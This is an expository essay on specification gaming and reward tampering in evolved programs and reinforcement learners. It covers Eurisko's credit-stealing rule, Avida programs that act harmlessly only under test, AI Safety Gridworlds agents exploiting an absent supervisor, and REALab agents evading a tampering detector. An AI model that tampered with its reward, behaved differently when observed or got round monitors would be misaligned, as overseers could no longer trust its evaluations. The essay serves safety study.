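The server calculated the fitness from these reports. A candidate could damage its own virtual machine, but it could not easily reach the population, the scores or the other 31 machines. Putting crashes in a separate category also makes it harder to mistake one for a pass. Schulte adds that the three possible results gave the search more guidance than pass or fail alone, which helped make up for having almost no other tests.

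The script inside the virtual machine was still within the candidate's reach, however, along with anything else stored there. Unless someone restores the machine after each run, one candidate's changes can also affect the next. The safest policy would be a clean machine for every candidate, but that takes time. Successful repairs of the router needed about 36,000 evaluations and 86.6 minutes on average. Across 32 machines, this comes to

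86.6 × 60 × 32 / 36,000 ≈ 4.6 seconds

of machine time for each evaluation. If starting a clean machine took another 30 seconds, the same search would last almost eleven hours. Restoring only the files that the tests use is much cheaper, but then the researcher has to think of all of them in advance.

Protecting the evaluation from the program being evaluated is an old precaution. In the 1980s, Douglas Lenat gave Eurisko, a program that could rewrite its own rules, a protected section of code that the rules could not change. The equivalent for GenProg is to keep the answers and scoring code outside the virtual machine and return only the candidate's output. This would have protected the answer files from deletion, but it would not have fixed the PHP tests. A script outside the virtual machine must still determine how each program ended, and it can misinterpret a crash just as easily.

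## Overflow that crashes opponents or cancels a penalty

The GenProg candidates that filled their host's memory gained nothing, because the search crashed along with them. In a 1997 student tournament, an evolved player won games because its opponents' programs ran out of memory.

The tournament was the final project in Risto Miikkulainen's graduate course on artificial intelligence at the University of Texas at Austin. According to Lehman and colleagues, the game was five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an infinite board, and students could use any technique. Most submitted ordinary search programs, which look some moves ahead and pick the most promising one. One student submitted an evolved neural network.

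### A network that could name any square

A neural network consists of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed function. Neuroevolution finds good weights with the same loop as genetic programming. The student's player was based on SANE (Symbiotic, Adaptive Neuro-Evolution), a method developed by David Moriarty and Miikkulainen. SANE already had a version for the board game Othello. It evolves individual units instead of whole networks. It repeatedly draws some units from a population, assembles them into a network, scores the network on the task and credits the score to every unit in it. The units with the best average scores become parents. A unit therefore spreads if the networks that contain it tend to win, regardless of how they win.

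A network that plays Othello can have one output for each of the 64 squares. That is impossible on an infinite board, so the student's network output the coordinates of its move instead. Its output units used an exponential function, so they could produce a very wide range of coordinates. In the simplest version, a unit with a weighted sum of s gives the coordinate e^s, so doubling all its incoming weights squares the coordinate. If the student had used outputs from 0 to 1 and scaled them to a chosen width, the network could never have moved beyond that width.

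### From a distant move to a forfeit

The evolved player started its games with a move extremely far away. Its opponents enlarged their stored copy of the board whenever a move fell outside it. Enlarging it this far took more memory than they had, so they crashed and forfeited the match.

This can easily happen. A 10,000 by 10,000 grid has 100 million squares, so at one byte each it needs 100 megabytes, more than most desktop computers had in 1997. A program could instead keep a list of the occupied squares, with four bytes for each coordinate and one for the player. After 20 moves the list takes 180 bytes, wherever the moves are.

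If both coordinates of the distant move are e^s, a full grid that reaches it has e^(2s) squares:

| Weighted sum s | Distance in squares | Memory for the grid |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 148 | 22 kilobytes |
| 7 | 1,097 | 1.2 megabytes |
| 9 | 8,103 | 66 megabytes |
| 11 | 59,874 | 3.6 gigabytes |
| 13 | 442,413 | 196 gigabytes |

A sum of 7 is harmless, but a sum of 11 would have crashed almost any computer of the time. At a sum of 13, more memory would not have helped a 32-bit program, because it can address only about 4.3 gigabytes.

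To crash an opponent, the move has to be far away both horizontally and vertically, unless the opponent always stores the board as a square grid. A grid 10,000 cells long and 20 wide needs only 200 kilobytes at one byte per cell. The evolved player also had to handle its own distant move without crashing. It presumably looked at only part of the board, because a network has a fixed number of inputs.

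### Why the move paid

Against an opponent that doesn't crash, a distant opening move wastes a turn. Whether it pays depends on how many opponents crash and how much the wasted turn costs. Suppose a player wins a share w of its games with normal play, against any kind of opponent. If it opens with the distant move, it wins every game against opponents that crash, which are a share q of the total, and a smaller share v of the games against the rest. The distant move is better if

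q + (1 − q) × v > w, which means q > (w − v) / (1 − v)

A decent player with w = 0.5 and v = 0.3 would need at least 29% of opponents to crash, while a poor one with w = 0.05 and v = 0.03 would need slightly more than 2%. Most networks play badly early in evolution, so wasting a turn reduces their chance of winning only slightly.

Selection favored this tampering because only the player that made the move gained from the crash. This advantage required the opponent to run in its own process, or at least to fail separately. If one program had run both players and the referee, running out of memory could have ended the match without a winner.

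When a program is scored on whether it wins, its opponent's program is part of the test. A sorting program's output is checked against a fixed rule, but a match result can improve either because one program gets better or because the other gets worse. Good play also makes things worse for an opponent, for example by blocking its row of four, and every move changes the opponent's memory because the opponent has to record it. But the distant move counts as tampering because it stopped the opponent's program, after which the result no longer depended on how well either side played.

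Putting the evolved player in a virtual machine would not have prevented this. Unlike in the deletion of GenProg's answer files, the harm came from the player's output, a pair of coordinates that the referee had to pass on.

### Gaps in the tournament story

Lehman and colleagues tell the story in one paragraph. They cite earlier papers for SANE and its use in Othello, but none for the tournament. Miikkulainen and Moriarty are co-authors of the collection, so the account probably comes from the teacher of the course, writing about twenty years later.

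They don't say which opponents the network played during training. They write that evolution discovered the move and that it "led to a lot of wins", which implies that crashes were already raising scores during the search. That would require the student to have trained the network against classmates' programs, or others that stored the board in the same way. If the network had trained against something else and crashed classmates' programs only on the day of the contest, the wins would have come too late to affect its evolution, and the tampering would have been accidental. They also don't give the number of games, so q can't be estimated.

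It is also unclear whether the move was legal. The board was infinitely large, yet the account calls the distant moves "nonexistent". If every square was available, the opponents had a bug, and a human player could fairly have won the same way. If there was a limit, the referee should have rejected the move. Lehman and colleagues seem closer to the first view, since they classify the story as "unintended debugging". They group the empty sorter and the deleted answer files separately, and blame those on badly specified fitness functions.

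They report that the crashes explained the wins, but not who discovered this, whether the results stood or whether anyone changed the rules. The tournament could have required each move to be within, say, 100 squares of an earlier one, which would hardly have affected normal play. Declaring a crashed game a draw would have been a worse remedy, because a player about to lose could then avoid the loss by crashing its opponent.

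### Brakes with a perfect score

Also in 1997, Robert Feldt of Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden was using genetic programming to evolve software to brake aircraft as they land. The aircraft hooks onto a cable attached to two drums of tape, and a computer controls the brakes on the drums. Lehman and colleagues place the system on an aircraft carrier, but Feldt (1998), in *Generating diverse software versions with genetic programming*, places it on a runway.

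Each candidate was a small program that set the brake pressure. The simulator ran it after every 10 metres of cable, with inputs such as the length of cable already out and the speed of the drum. The aircraft weighed between 4,000 and 25,000 kilograms and arrived at 30 to 100 metres per second. The program had to stop them within 335 metres without exceeding three limits:

- 360 kilonewtons of force on the cable or tape
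- 2.8 g of deceleration for the pilot
- the force that the aircraft's structure could take at the hook

Stopping from 100 metres per second within 335 metres takes a steady deceleration of about 1.5 g, so there was some room between braking too gently and braking too hard. The fitness function added up penalties for breaking the limits or overrunning the distance, and a perfect program scored zero.

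Feldt expected the search to take many generations, but according to Lehman and colleagues, it produced nearly perfect programs almost immediately, even for heavy bombers. He found no bug in the evolutionary algorithm and began to suspect the simulator. The programs were creating a force so large that the calculation overflowed and sometimes recorded it as zero. The simulator then calculated no stress on the aircraft, cable or pilot, and applied no penalty.

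One problem with this explanation is that a force of zero doesn't stop an aircraft. Under the published fitness function, an aircraft that rolled past 335 metres got at least 80% of the maximum overrun penalty. The explanation works only if the simulator slowed the aircraft with one number and calculated the stress from another, or if the early fitness function was different. An overflow to zero is also odd. Whole numbers can roll over to zero like a car's mileage counter, but the evolved programs used floating-point numbers, which normally become "infinity" when they get too large.

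Feldt had given another explanation much earlier. Feldt (2002), in *Biomimetic Software Engineering Techniques for Dependability*, writes that the programs got a perfect score by outputting NotANumber at a crucial step. This value, usually written NaN, is what a computer returns for an undefined calculation such as 0/0. Any test of whether NaN is greater than another number comes out false. Here is a reconstruction of a simulator in which that would be enough:

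```
while speed > 0 and position < 335:
    get brake pressure from the program
    calculate force, deceleration, speed and position
penalty = 0
if position > 335:         add overrun penalty
if cable force > 360000:   add cable penalty
if deceleration > 2.8 g:   add pilot penalty
if hook force > its limit: add hook penalty
```

If the brake pressure is NaN, everything calculated from it is NaN too. "Speed > 0" is then false, so the loop ends as if the aircraft had stopped. The other four tests are also false, so the penalty stays at zero. Feldt's programs could always add, subtract, multiply and divide, so for any input x, they could produce NaN with (x − x)/(x − x) unless the system had a special rule for dividing by zero. Reversing the tests would close the loophole. For example, "add a penalty unless force ≤ 360000" would penalise NaN because that comparison is also false.

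The two explanations may describe the same fault. A calculation that overflows to infinity can produce NaN one step later, since infinity minus infinity is undefined. Java, the language of the published simulator, also turns NaN into 0 when converting it to a whole number. Feldt is a co-author of the 2018 collection, so both versions probably come from him. The 2002 version was written closer to the event and explains the perfect score better.

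Either way, this was a loophole, because the braking programs changed no files and, unlike the tic-tac-toe player, disabled no other process. Checking that the candidate's output was within a sensible range before using it would have worked in both cases. For the brakes, that check would reject NaN and any pressure above a real brake's maximum.

### Using evolution to look for faults

Feldt fixed the simulator, reviewed it again for similar faults and restarted the experiment. His results, published in 1998, show how suspicious the early perfect scores were. He ran the search 80 times, each with 1,000 programs for 200 generations, and tested the best program from each run on 10,000 simulated landings. The best of these 80 programs failed 392 landings, and the average was about 1,299 failures. The paper calls the evaluation environment "a single point of failure" that must be free from errors,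 but doesn't mention the fault that the early programs had exploited.

Feldt then used evolved programs to learn about the problem itself. *Genetic Programming as an Explorative Tool in Early Software Development Phases* (Feldt, 1999) examined where 400 evolved controllers failed. Some failures clustered near particular combinations of weight and speed, because the requirements gave the permitted hook force only at certain points. None of the controllers exceeded the limit on the cable, which suggested that a weaker and cheaper cable might be enough. Both findings were worth raising with a customer before anyone wrote the real software, although Feldt warned that what is hard for evolved programs might not be hard for human programmers.

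By 2002 Feldt had designed a tool called WISE to find faults on purpose. WISE evolves tests for software that a person is writing, whereas the braking experiment evolved programs and revealed a fault by accident. The search favours tests that show behaviour the developer hasn't seen yet, and the developer decides whether that behaviour is correct. In a small case study, the prototype found problems in both the software it tested and the specification. Lehman and colleagues write that others later recognised Feldt's work as important in the early development of search-based software engineering, which applies search algorithms to tasks such as testing.

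However, the case study doesn't show how much evolution contributed. Feldt did not compare the tool with random search, partly because the developer guides the tool while it runs and it was unclear what a fair random version would be.

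## Credit records, test conditions and rewards within a learner's reach

Feldt's WISE left the final judgement on each result to a person. Lenat had worked in a similar way about twenty years earlier with Eurisko, which invented and rewrote rules of thumb. After every 12 hours or so of machine time, he read the new rules, deleted the ones he thought were wrong and rewarded the ones he liked. Between these reviews, Eurisko rated the rules itself, and one rule got almost the highest possible rating by getting itself credited with other rules' discoveries.

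### Rule H59

*EURISKO* (Lenat, 1983) describes a program that stored all its knowledge in records called units. It had units for mathematical concepts, the weapons in a war game and its own rules. A rule could therefore examine and change other rules just as it changed facts about numbers.

Each unit had a worth between 0 and 1000. Eurisko raised or lowered it according to how useful the unit had been, for example how little computing time it had wasted and whether changes to it had produced anything useful. When Eurisko looked for analogies between an "energy gun" and other weapons and found little, it lowered that unit's worth from 500 to 400. One of Eurisko's guidelines was to prefer rules with higher worth, other things being equal.

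H59 was one of the first rules Eurisko invented, and it quickly reached a worth of 999. Lenat's group was excited but couldn't see what was so good about it. After monitoring it carefully, they found that whenever a conjecture of high worth appeared, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers.

Lenat doesn't give the formula for sharing out credit. As an illustration, suppose a rule starts at 500, and each valuable conjecture with its name on it closes a fifth of the remaining distance to 1000. After k such conjectures, its worth is

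1000 − 500 × 0.8^k

which passes 999 at the 28th conjecture. An honest rule would have to help make 28 good conjectures. H59 only had to run after other rules had made them.

This was tampering, because H59 changed the credit record Eurisko used to calculate its rating. It was selected tampering, because the false credit raised H59's worth above its rivals'. Eurisko also exploited loopholes, most famously in Traveller, a war game in which players design fleets of spaceships. Its fleets won the national tournament in 1981 and 1982. Under the rules, a hit on the crew reduced its number to the next lower power of ten. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100, which was still enough. That design followed the game's rules as written and altered no records.

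### Why the cure had to be outside the rules

Lenat found this kind of cheating hard to prevent because the rules had full access to Eurisko's code and could change any safeguard he added. If he had written a rule that removed a name from the discoverers unless the named rule had been running at the time, that safeguard would have been another unit, with a worth that other rules could lower and conditions they could edit.

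Eurisko constantly changed its rules as experiments. In one, it replaced "and" with "or" in a condition of a rule called H12. The new version was no better, so Eurisko deleted it and wrote several rules against making such changes. The same experiment on a safeguard could have disabled it by accident, and a second safeguard to protect the first would have been just as easy to edit.

Lenat's solution was a small "meta-level" of code that the rest of the system could not modify. This ended the regress, but he doesn't say what the protected code did. Protecting only the calculation of worth would not have been enough, because H59 could still have earned a high rating by writing its name into the list of discoverers. The protected code would also have had to write the names itself, or check them against its own log of which rules had run.

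The protection cost little. Lenat had originally wanted Eurisko to improve its own control code, but its attempts always produced bugs.

The rules could still damage one another. One rule was that all machine-invented rules were terrible and should be deleted, and it happened to be among the first that Eurisko deleted. In another experiment, Eurisko learned about the basic symbols of Lisp, the language it was written in, and could then wreck its own working environment by overwriting parts of them. Lenat mentions no rule that gained from this, so the tampering looks accidental.

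H59 is weak evidence about blind search. Eurisko changed its fleets at random at first, but soon used patterns in the results to form rules that guided later changes. In a separate simulation of animal evolution, Lenat found almost no progress with random mutations and rapid progress when he used rules to choose them. Eurisko also had units describing about half of its own functions, which gave it far more information about its own workings than GenProg had. Lenat gave himself 60% of the credit for the tournament win and Eurisko 40%. He doesn't explain how Eurisko arrived at H59, so it is impossible to tell how much of that guidance it needed to produce the rule.

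### Programs that stopped copying during a test

Avida is a computer world in which small programs copy themselves and compete for processor time. A program that performs certain tasks on the numbers it receives gets to run faster, and so copies itself faster. Charles Ofria wanted to study how programs evolve to withstand high mutation rates. Improvements in speed would have confused the results, so he tried to remove every mutation that made a program copy faster.

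According to Lehman and colleagues, Ofria's system paused at each mutation and measured the mutant's copying rate in an isolated test environment. The system deleted any mutant that copied faster than its parent and left the others in the population. Copying rates remained constant for a while, as he expected, and then began to rise.

He eventually found that the test always supplied the same inputs. Some programs had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those inputs, so they looked harmless in the test but copied quickly everywhere else.

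Lehman and colleagues compare this to playing dead in front of a predator, but a single condition in the program is enough:

```
if the inputs are the ones used in the test:  stop
otherwise:  perform the tasks and make copies
```

Such a condition could have evolved in two steps, which may explain why the rates stayed flat at first. A mutation that stops a program on one set of inputs does it almost no harm if those inputs are rare in the ordinary world. The test wouldn't remove the mutant either, because it copies more slowly there than its parent. Its descendants can then gain any number of improvements without being removed, because neither parent nor offspring copies itself in the test, so the offspring is never faster.

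The programs exploited a loophole, since they changed nothing in the test environment. Unlike the empty sorter, which gave the same useless output wherever it ran, they behaved differently when they were being tested. More tests with the same inputs would not have helped.

Ofria first tried to fix the problem by drawing the test inputs from the same random distribution as the ordinary ones. This helped, but copying rates continued to rise because programs evolved that only sometimes performed the tasks that increased their speed. A program could do this without a random-number generator, for example by performing a task only when one of its inputs was even.

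A program that performs a task half the time has a 50% chance of passing a single test. If it passes, it can benefit from the task for as long as it keeps copying. The table shows the trade-off for a task that doubles a program's speed while the program performs it.

| How often it performs the task | Chance of passing one test | Chance of passing ten tests | Average speed afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
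| 10% of the time | 90% | 35% | 1.1 |
| 50% of the time | 50% | 0.1% | 1.5 |
| 90% of the time | 10% | 1 in 10 billion | 1.9 |

Testing each mutant ten times would have removed the programs that sped up the most, but about a third of those that sped up by 10% would still have passed. Several small improvements in a row could then add up to a large one.

Ofria finally fixed the problem by dropping the separate test. He tracked copying rates along each line of descent and removed, in real time, any program that would otherwise have copied faster than its ancestors. This meant a program could pass only by copying slowly in the environment where its copies counted.

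Lehman and colleagues, who include Ofria, tell the whole story in two paragraphs and leave out copying rates, program code and the number of generations. Their account makes clear the order of the repairs, but not how quickly evolution got around each one.

### Agents that can reach their own reward

In reinforcement learning, a single program called an agent learns by trial and error. It takes an action, receives a number called a reward, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that led to high rewards. If the agent can change the reward signal directly, it may learn to do that instead of its task. Researchers call this reward tampering or wireheading. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) distinguishes it from exploiting a loophole in a badly chosen reward.

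Leike, Martic and colleagues at DeepMind built a set of tiny worlds to study such failures in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017). Each is a grid of at most 10 by 10 squares, and the agent moves left, right, up or down. Besides the agent's reward, each world has a hidden score for what its designers really wanted.

In one world, the agent has to water tomato plants by walking over them. Each plant has a 3% chance of drying out at each step, and the reward is the number of plants that look watered. When the agent stands on a square that contains a bucket, the bucket covers its head and every plant looks watered, so the agent gets the highest possible reward while the plants dry out.

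Another world resembles Ofria's test. A supervisor is present in half of the episodes, and the agent can see whether it is there. A short route to the goal crosses a forbidden square, and the agent loses 30 points for crossing it only if the supervisor is present. The designers wanted the agent to take the long route every time.

Leike and colleagues trained two standard learners, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps in each world. Both learned to stand in the bucket, and both took the short route when the supervisor was absent. The researchers ran each learner with 20 random seeds and discarded the worst 25% of runs, so the averages don't show how often an ordinary run would have failed. The results weren't surprising, since the rewards favoured this behaviour and nothing in either learner's design discouraged it. The experiment was useful mainly because it turned an abstract worry into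 a test that other researchers could run.

In a third world, the agent could damage its own learning process. It got 50 points for reaching a gold coin and 5 for drinking a flask of whisky on the way, but drinking made it move at random 90% of the time. Rainbow normally uses Q-learning, which estimates how well the agent would do if it always chose the best action from then on. That estimate leaves out the random moves, so the whisky appeared to add 5 points with no drawback, and the agent drank it. When Rainbow used Sarsa, an update rule that takes the agent's actual random moves into account, it learned to walk around the flask.

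### A reward made of two blocks

Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020) designed *REALab* so that tampering would follow from the ordinary physics of a simulated world, rather than from a special square with a built-in effect, like the bucket. An agent collects apples in a three-dimensional environment, and its reward is the distance between two blocks on the floor. To give a reward of 1, the simulator places the second block one unit from the first block's original position. The agent then receives the actual distance between the blocks, which can differ from 1 if the first block has moved.

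If the agent pushes the second block, the simulator puts it back when it writes the next reward, so any gain lasts one step. Moving the first block has a permanent effect, because the simulator keeps measuring from where that block used to be. If the agent moves the first block 50 units in the right direction, every later reward is 50 too high.

In a companion paper, *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020), Uesato, Kumar and colleagues tested several learners in a room with small apples worth 1 point each and a large one worth 10 behind a locked door. They counted an episode as tampering if the reward the agent received ever differed from the true reward by more than 10. The last column in the table shows the points the agent really earned.

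| Learner | Episodes with tampering | Average true score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Q-learning from approval | 26% | 9.5 |
| Q-learning from decoupled approval | 12% | 11.9 |
| Policy gradient from approval | 18% | 13.4 |
| Policy gradient from decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Ordinary learning with a secure reward | 6% | 14.8 |

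The ordinary learner went straight to the blocks and ignored the apples. The learner in the last row received a reward that did not depend on the blocks, yet it disturbed them in 6% of episodes. That rate is a useful estimate of accidental tampering in this room. Kumar and colleagues say they have no principled way to tell active tampering from a failure to keep the blocks in place, and they recommend comparing each learner with a baseline like this one.

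The detector was a neural network trained on recordings of tampering. It caught every episode of tampering by an ordinary learner it had not seen before. The researchers then trained an agent with a penalty whenever the detector signalled possible tampering, and ended the episode if the signal was strong. The agent eventually learned to go back and forth between the blocks, moving each a little at a time, and in 46% of episodes it tampered without the detector ending the episode. The detector was now part of the evaluation, and the agent learned to exploit a loophole in it, as the evolved programs had in Ofria's test.

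### Feedback on an action the agent did not take

The approval learners in the table instead received a supervisor's ratings of how good an action would be, including its later consequences, and the agent chose the action with the highest immediate rating. This alone reduced tampering, since the agent gained nothing by walking across the room to reach the blocks. But the agent still moved the blocks when its route to the apples passed close to them.

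Decoupled approval removes most of this remaining incentive. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from its current policy. It carries out the first and asks the supervisor to rate the second. The rating affects only the second action.

Suppose there are two actions, each with a 50% chance of being drawn. Working deserves a rating of 1 and tampering a rating of 0, but carrying out the tampering action adds 100 to whatever rating arrives. An ordinary approval learner sees 1 for working and 100 for tampering, so it learns to tamper. The decoupled learner sees the following:

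| Action it asks about | Rating if it works | Rating if it tampers | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working | 1 | 101 | 51 |
| Tampering | 0 | 100 | 50 |

Tampering raises both averages by 50, so working keeps its lead of 1. The general proof for policy-gradient learning, which adjusts the probabilities of actions directly, follows the same idea. If k is the action in question, d its true rating and c the amount added by tampering, the average update is

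E[(d + c) × g(k)] = E[d × g(k)] + E[c] × E[g(k)]

where g(k) is the change that would make k more likely. The last term splits into two averages because the agent draws its two actions independently. It is zero because the probabilities must always add up to 1, so increases for some actions balance decreases for others. What remains is the update that the agent would have made without tampering.

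The proof assumes that tampering adds the same amount to every rating. It would not hold for an action that raised only its own rating, much as H59 gave credit only to itself. Uesato and colleagues think this assumption is too strong for many real settings and suspect that it fails even in REALab, though the method worked well there. They also assumed an accurate supervisor. In the experiments, the supervisor was a network trained on the secure reward, so it could already do the task before the agent started. If people supervised instead, they would have to judge actions they never saw the agent carry out, for about 100 million steps at the scale of these experiments. Most of the results are averages over only two training runs.

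### A reset button that stopped agents learning

A newer experiment gives a different picture of how tampering does harm. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, trained small agents with PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, in a grid where they had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. Besides the reward for reaching the goal, the agents had three "needs", which they could relieve by seeing new views, picking things up and opening doors. Each need h was a number from 0 to 1 that started at 0.5 and grew over time. The total drive was the sum of their squares:

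D = h₁² + h₂² + h₃²

An agent received a reward whenever the drive D fell and a penalty whenever it rose. Over a whole episode, these amounts add up to D at the start minus D at the end, so the total can never exceed the starting value of 3 × 0.5² = 0.75.

Metoyer then gave the agents an action that set all three needs to zero. Agents with this action solved the task in 2 of 80 training runs, compared with 71 of 80 runs without it, using the same random seeds. In a second task, agents succeeded in 0 of 20 runs with the action and 20 of 20 without it.

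The reward favours solving the task. Reaching the goal quickly is worth nearly 1, and on each of 200 sampled layouts some successful route earned more than the 0.75 available without success. The best plan is to press the button once or twice and then solve the task. The agents didn't learn to press the button persistently. Their choices stayed close to random, so they had barely learned anything.

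The formula suggests part of the reason. Picking up the key when that need is at 0.5 earns a reward of about 0.25, which guides the agent towards the door. If the agent has just pressed the button, the need is near zero and the key earns almost nothing. But the loss of guidance can't be the full explanation, because in one comparison 11 of 20 agents without needs solved the task, compared with 1 of 20 agents with needs they could reset. The rewards from the button must also have interfered with learning from the goal. A penalty of 0.1 per press restored success in every run, while with a penalty of 0.01 only 3 of 20 runs succeeded.

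### What exploration has to find first

In all these experiments, the agent had to tamper by chance before it could learn to tamper. Q-learning makes this easy to see. The agent keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward that will follow action a in situation s. After taking the action, it corrects the estimate:

new Q(s, a) = old Q(s, a) + α × (reward + γ × best Q in the next situation − old Q(s, a))

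Here α is the size of the correction and γ is the weight given to future rewards. If the agent never takes an action, it never receives the reward that would correct its estimate for that action. A neural network carries over some information from similar situations, but it can't learn the special effect of a bucket the agent has never entered.

A learner's chance of finding a way to tamper depends mostly on how many particular moves the tampering requires. With four possible moves, an agent moving at random makes a given sequence of three moves once in 64 tries on average. A sequence of ten takes about a million tries, and one of twenty about a trillion. Pressing Metoyer's button was one of seven actions, so an untrained agent had a 95% chance of pressing it within the first 20 steps. Rainbow began with random moves in a grid of at most 100 squares, so it would soon have walked into the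 bucket.

These experiments therefore show what learners do once tampering is easy to find, but not how often they would find it in a system whose designer hadn't put it there. Kumar and colleagues suggest that discovery is more likely when a single command can set off a long series of smaller actions, because an elaborate kind of tampering may then be only one choice away. It is also more likely when the reward mechanism is close to the work itself, as when an agent's route to the apples passes the blocks.

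Agents with prior knowledge depend less on luck to find exploits. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) warns that an advanced system might use reasoning to discover forms of tampering it never had a chance to try in training. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) found that language models exploited the gridworlds without any training on them.

Selection over a population also begins with chance, but here chance changes a program, and no program has to learn from its own rewards. A mutant can tamper with its evaluation the first time it runs, and the search copies it if it scores well. A change can also survive for many generations before it becomes useful, as the stopping condition in Avida may have done. An agent that learns from reward can keep a useless habit in this way only by accident.

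Selection and a single agent's learning also differ in what counts as a gain. The GenProg candidate that gave its rivals perfect scores too had no selective advantage over them. A single agent has no rivals to beat, and it becomes more likely to repeat any action that earns more reward than it expected.

In *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, Metoyer (2026) combined the two kinds of search. An evolutionary algorithm chose the strengths and growth rates of the needs, which Metoyer would otherwise have designed by hand. It scored 120 candidate rewards by how well fresh agents learned two tasks with each one. The selected reward worked well on the key-and-door task, where agents' success rate averaged 0.829 over all of training. When Metoyer trained new agents with the same reward and added a free reset button, the average fell to 0.136, below that of agents trained on the task reward alone.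 The button had not existed during the search, so no candidate reward had lost fitness for being easy to tamper with.

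## Why a few hundred random edits can be enough

The evolutionary algorithm in Metoyer's last experiment scored only 120 candidates, and a typical GenProg run scored a few hundred. These searches make random or local changes and have no model of how the evaluation works. They can still find programs that pass, as long as the edits they can make often produce such programs.

### What the searches cost

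In their 2010 experiments on assembly code, Schulte and colleagues used a population of 40 and at most ten generations, so one run scored up to about 400 candidates. A repair took an average of 63.6 evaluations in C and 74.4 in assembly. These figures are the average number of evaluations in a successful run (40.1 for C, 25.3 for assembly) divided by the share of runs that succeeded (63% and 34%), which assumes that many runs proceed in parallel and all stop at the first success.

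The averages combine widely varying results. On three small Unix utilities, the assembly search succeeded in 60% to 98% of runs, and the same calculation gives 40 to 46 evaluations per repair. On the other four programs, it succeeded in only 1% or 2% of runs, which gives 775 to 2,700. Running those searches one after another would take far more evaluations, because each failed run could use its full 400.

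The assembly repairs were also very small. Schulte and colleagues credit each of the 238 successful runs to a single operation: 99 to swaps, 78 to deletions, 61 to insertions and none to crossover. For every program, the average successful run used fewer than 40 evaluations, which is less than one full population. Many repairs were therefore probably found by chance, before selection had any effect.

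GenProg's largest early trial allowed ten times as many candidates, about 4,000 per defect. In *A Systematic Study of Automated Program Repair* (2012), Le Goues, Dewey-Vogt and colleagues ran ten parallel searches on each of 105 defects, again with 40 candidates per generation and at most ten generations. They reported repairs for 55 of the defects, and the whole experiment cost $403 in rented computer time.

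Le Goues, Weimer and Forrest (2012) examined the same defects more closely in *Representations and Operators for Improving Evolutionary Software Repair*. The repairs averaged 2.1 edits, and 1.2 after GenProg removed the ones that made no difference to the tests. On the subset of defects they used to compare settings, a successful search took about 67 evaluations.

All these figures are for accepted repairs, and none of the three papers reports how many evaluations it took to find an exploit. But GenProg accepted a repair when it passed the tests, and a later audit found that most of the repairs it accepted were wrong. So in many cases, a small number of evaluations was enough to find a program that passed the tests without being correct.

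### The chance of finding something in 400 tries

Let p be the chance that one random edit produces a passing program. The chance that n edits all fail is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one success is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

The table gives this chance for one population of 40, one full run of 400 and ten runs with 4,000 candidates in all.

| Chance per edit (p) | 40 tries | 400 tries | 4,000 tries |
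|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 87% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 1 in 500 | 8% | 55% | almost 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.4% | 4% | 33% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.004% | 0.04% | 0.4% |

Suppose one in 500 random edits produces an exploit and one in a million produces a true fix. A run of 400 edits then has about a 55% chance of finding the exploit and a 0.04% chance of finding the fix. These rates are illustrative, and real ones vary enormously. In the short sorting program, nine of the sixteen simple edits passed the order check. Five random tries would therefore find a passing edit 98% of the time.

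The formula assumes independent tries with the same chance of success, but in real runs later candidates inherit earlier edits. In the assembly results, 75% of runs succeeded for one version of uniq, a utility that removes repeated lines. If each run had made 400 independent tries, that rate would imply a p of about 1 in 290, and successful runs would have averaged about 156 evaluations. They averaged 30.8. Runs that didn't succeed early mostly failed, perhaps because later candidates had already collected an edit that broke something. If so, a run of 400 evaluations contained far fewer than 400 independent chances to succeed.

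### Which passing program comes first

GenProg stops at the first program that passes every test. If each edit has a chance e of producing an exploit and a chance f of producing a true fix, the first passing program is an exploit with probability

e / (e + f)

For the rates above, that is 2,000 times out of 2,001. The formula doesn't depend on the number of tries, so a larger budget makes the search more likely to find something but doesn't change the chance that what it finds is an exploit.

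Long and Rinard (2016), in *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation Systems*, measured how common the two kinds of program are. They call a patch plausible if it gives correct outputs on every input in the test suite, whether or not it is right elsewhere. They used two newer repair tools, SPR and Prophet, and let them continue for up to 12 hours instead of stopping at the first plausible patch. With SPR's standard settings, the totals were:

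| Defects | Plausible patches | Correct patches |
|---|---|---|
| 13 in PHP | 197 | 15 |
| 11 in other programs | 2,558 | 8 |

About one in 13 plausible patches was correct for PHP, but only about one in 320 for the other programs. Long and Rinard attribute the difference to PHP's 8,471 tests, roughly ten times as many as any other program had. The totals pool all the defects, so a few badly tested ones may account for many of the wrong patches. Most of the wrong patches were probably ordinary mistakes, less striking than an empty sorter, but they passed for the same reason.

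Giving the tools more kinds of edit and more places to make them didn't help. With Prophet's standard settings, the search space contained a correct patch for 19 defects, and the first plausible patch it found was correct for 15 of them. The largest search space contained a correct patch for 24 defects, but the first plausible patch was correct for only 6. The extra candidates took more time to test, and more incorrect patches passed the tests.

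Prophet had 15 successes, far more than trying candidates in a random order would give. It starts with the candidates that most resemble patches human programmers wrote, so it reaches likely fixes early. GenProg had some guidance about where to edit, but its only measure of a candidate's quality was the tests.

### Short expressions and nearby edits

How common an exploit is depends largely on how few choices the search has to get right. GenProg's 2012 settings allow a rough calculation. To make a mutation, it chose with equal probability between deleting a statement, inserting one and replacing one. It chose the place according to a weight, which was 1 for a statement that only the failing tests executed and 0.1 for one that passing tests executed too. The weights added up to 110 on average, so the chance of deleting one particular statement of weight 1 was

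1/3 × 1/110 = 1/330

In 400 independent tries, GenProg would have about a 70% chance of making that deletion at least once. To insert a particular statement at the same place, it must also pick the right statement to copy. With 1,000 to choose from, the chance falls to 1 in 330,000 per try, or about 0.12% in 400 tries.

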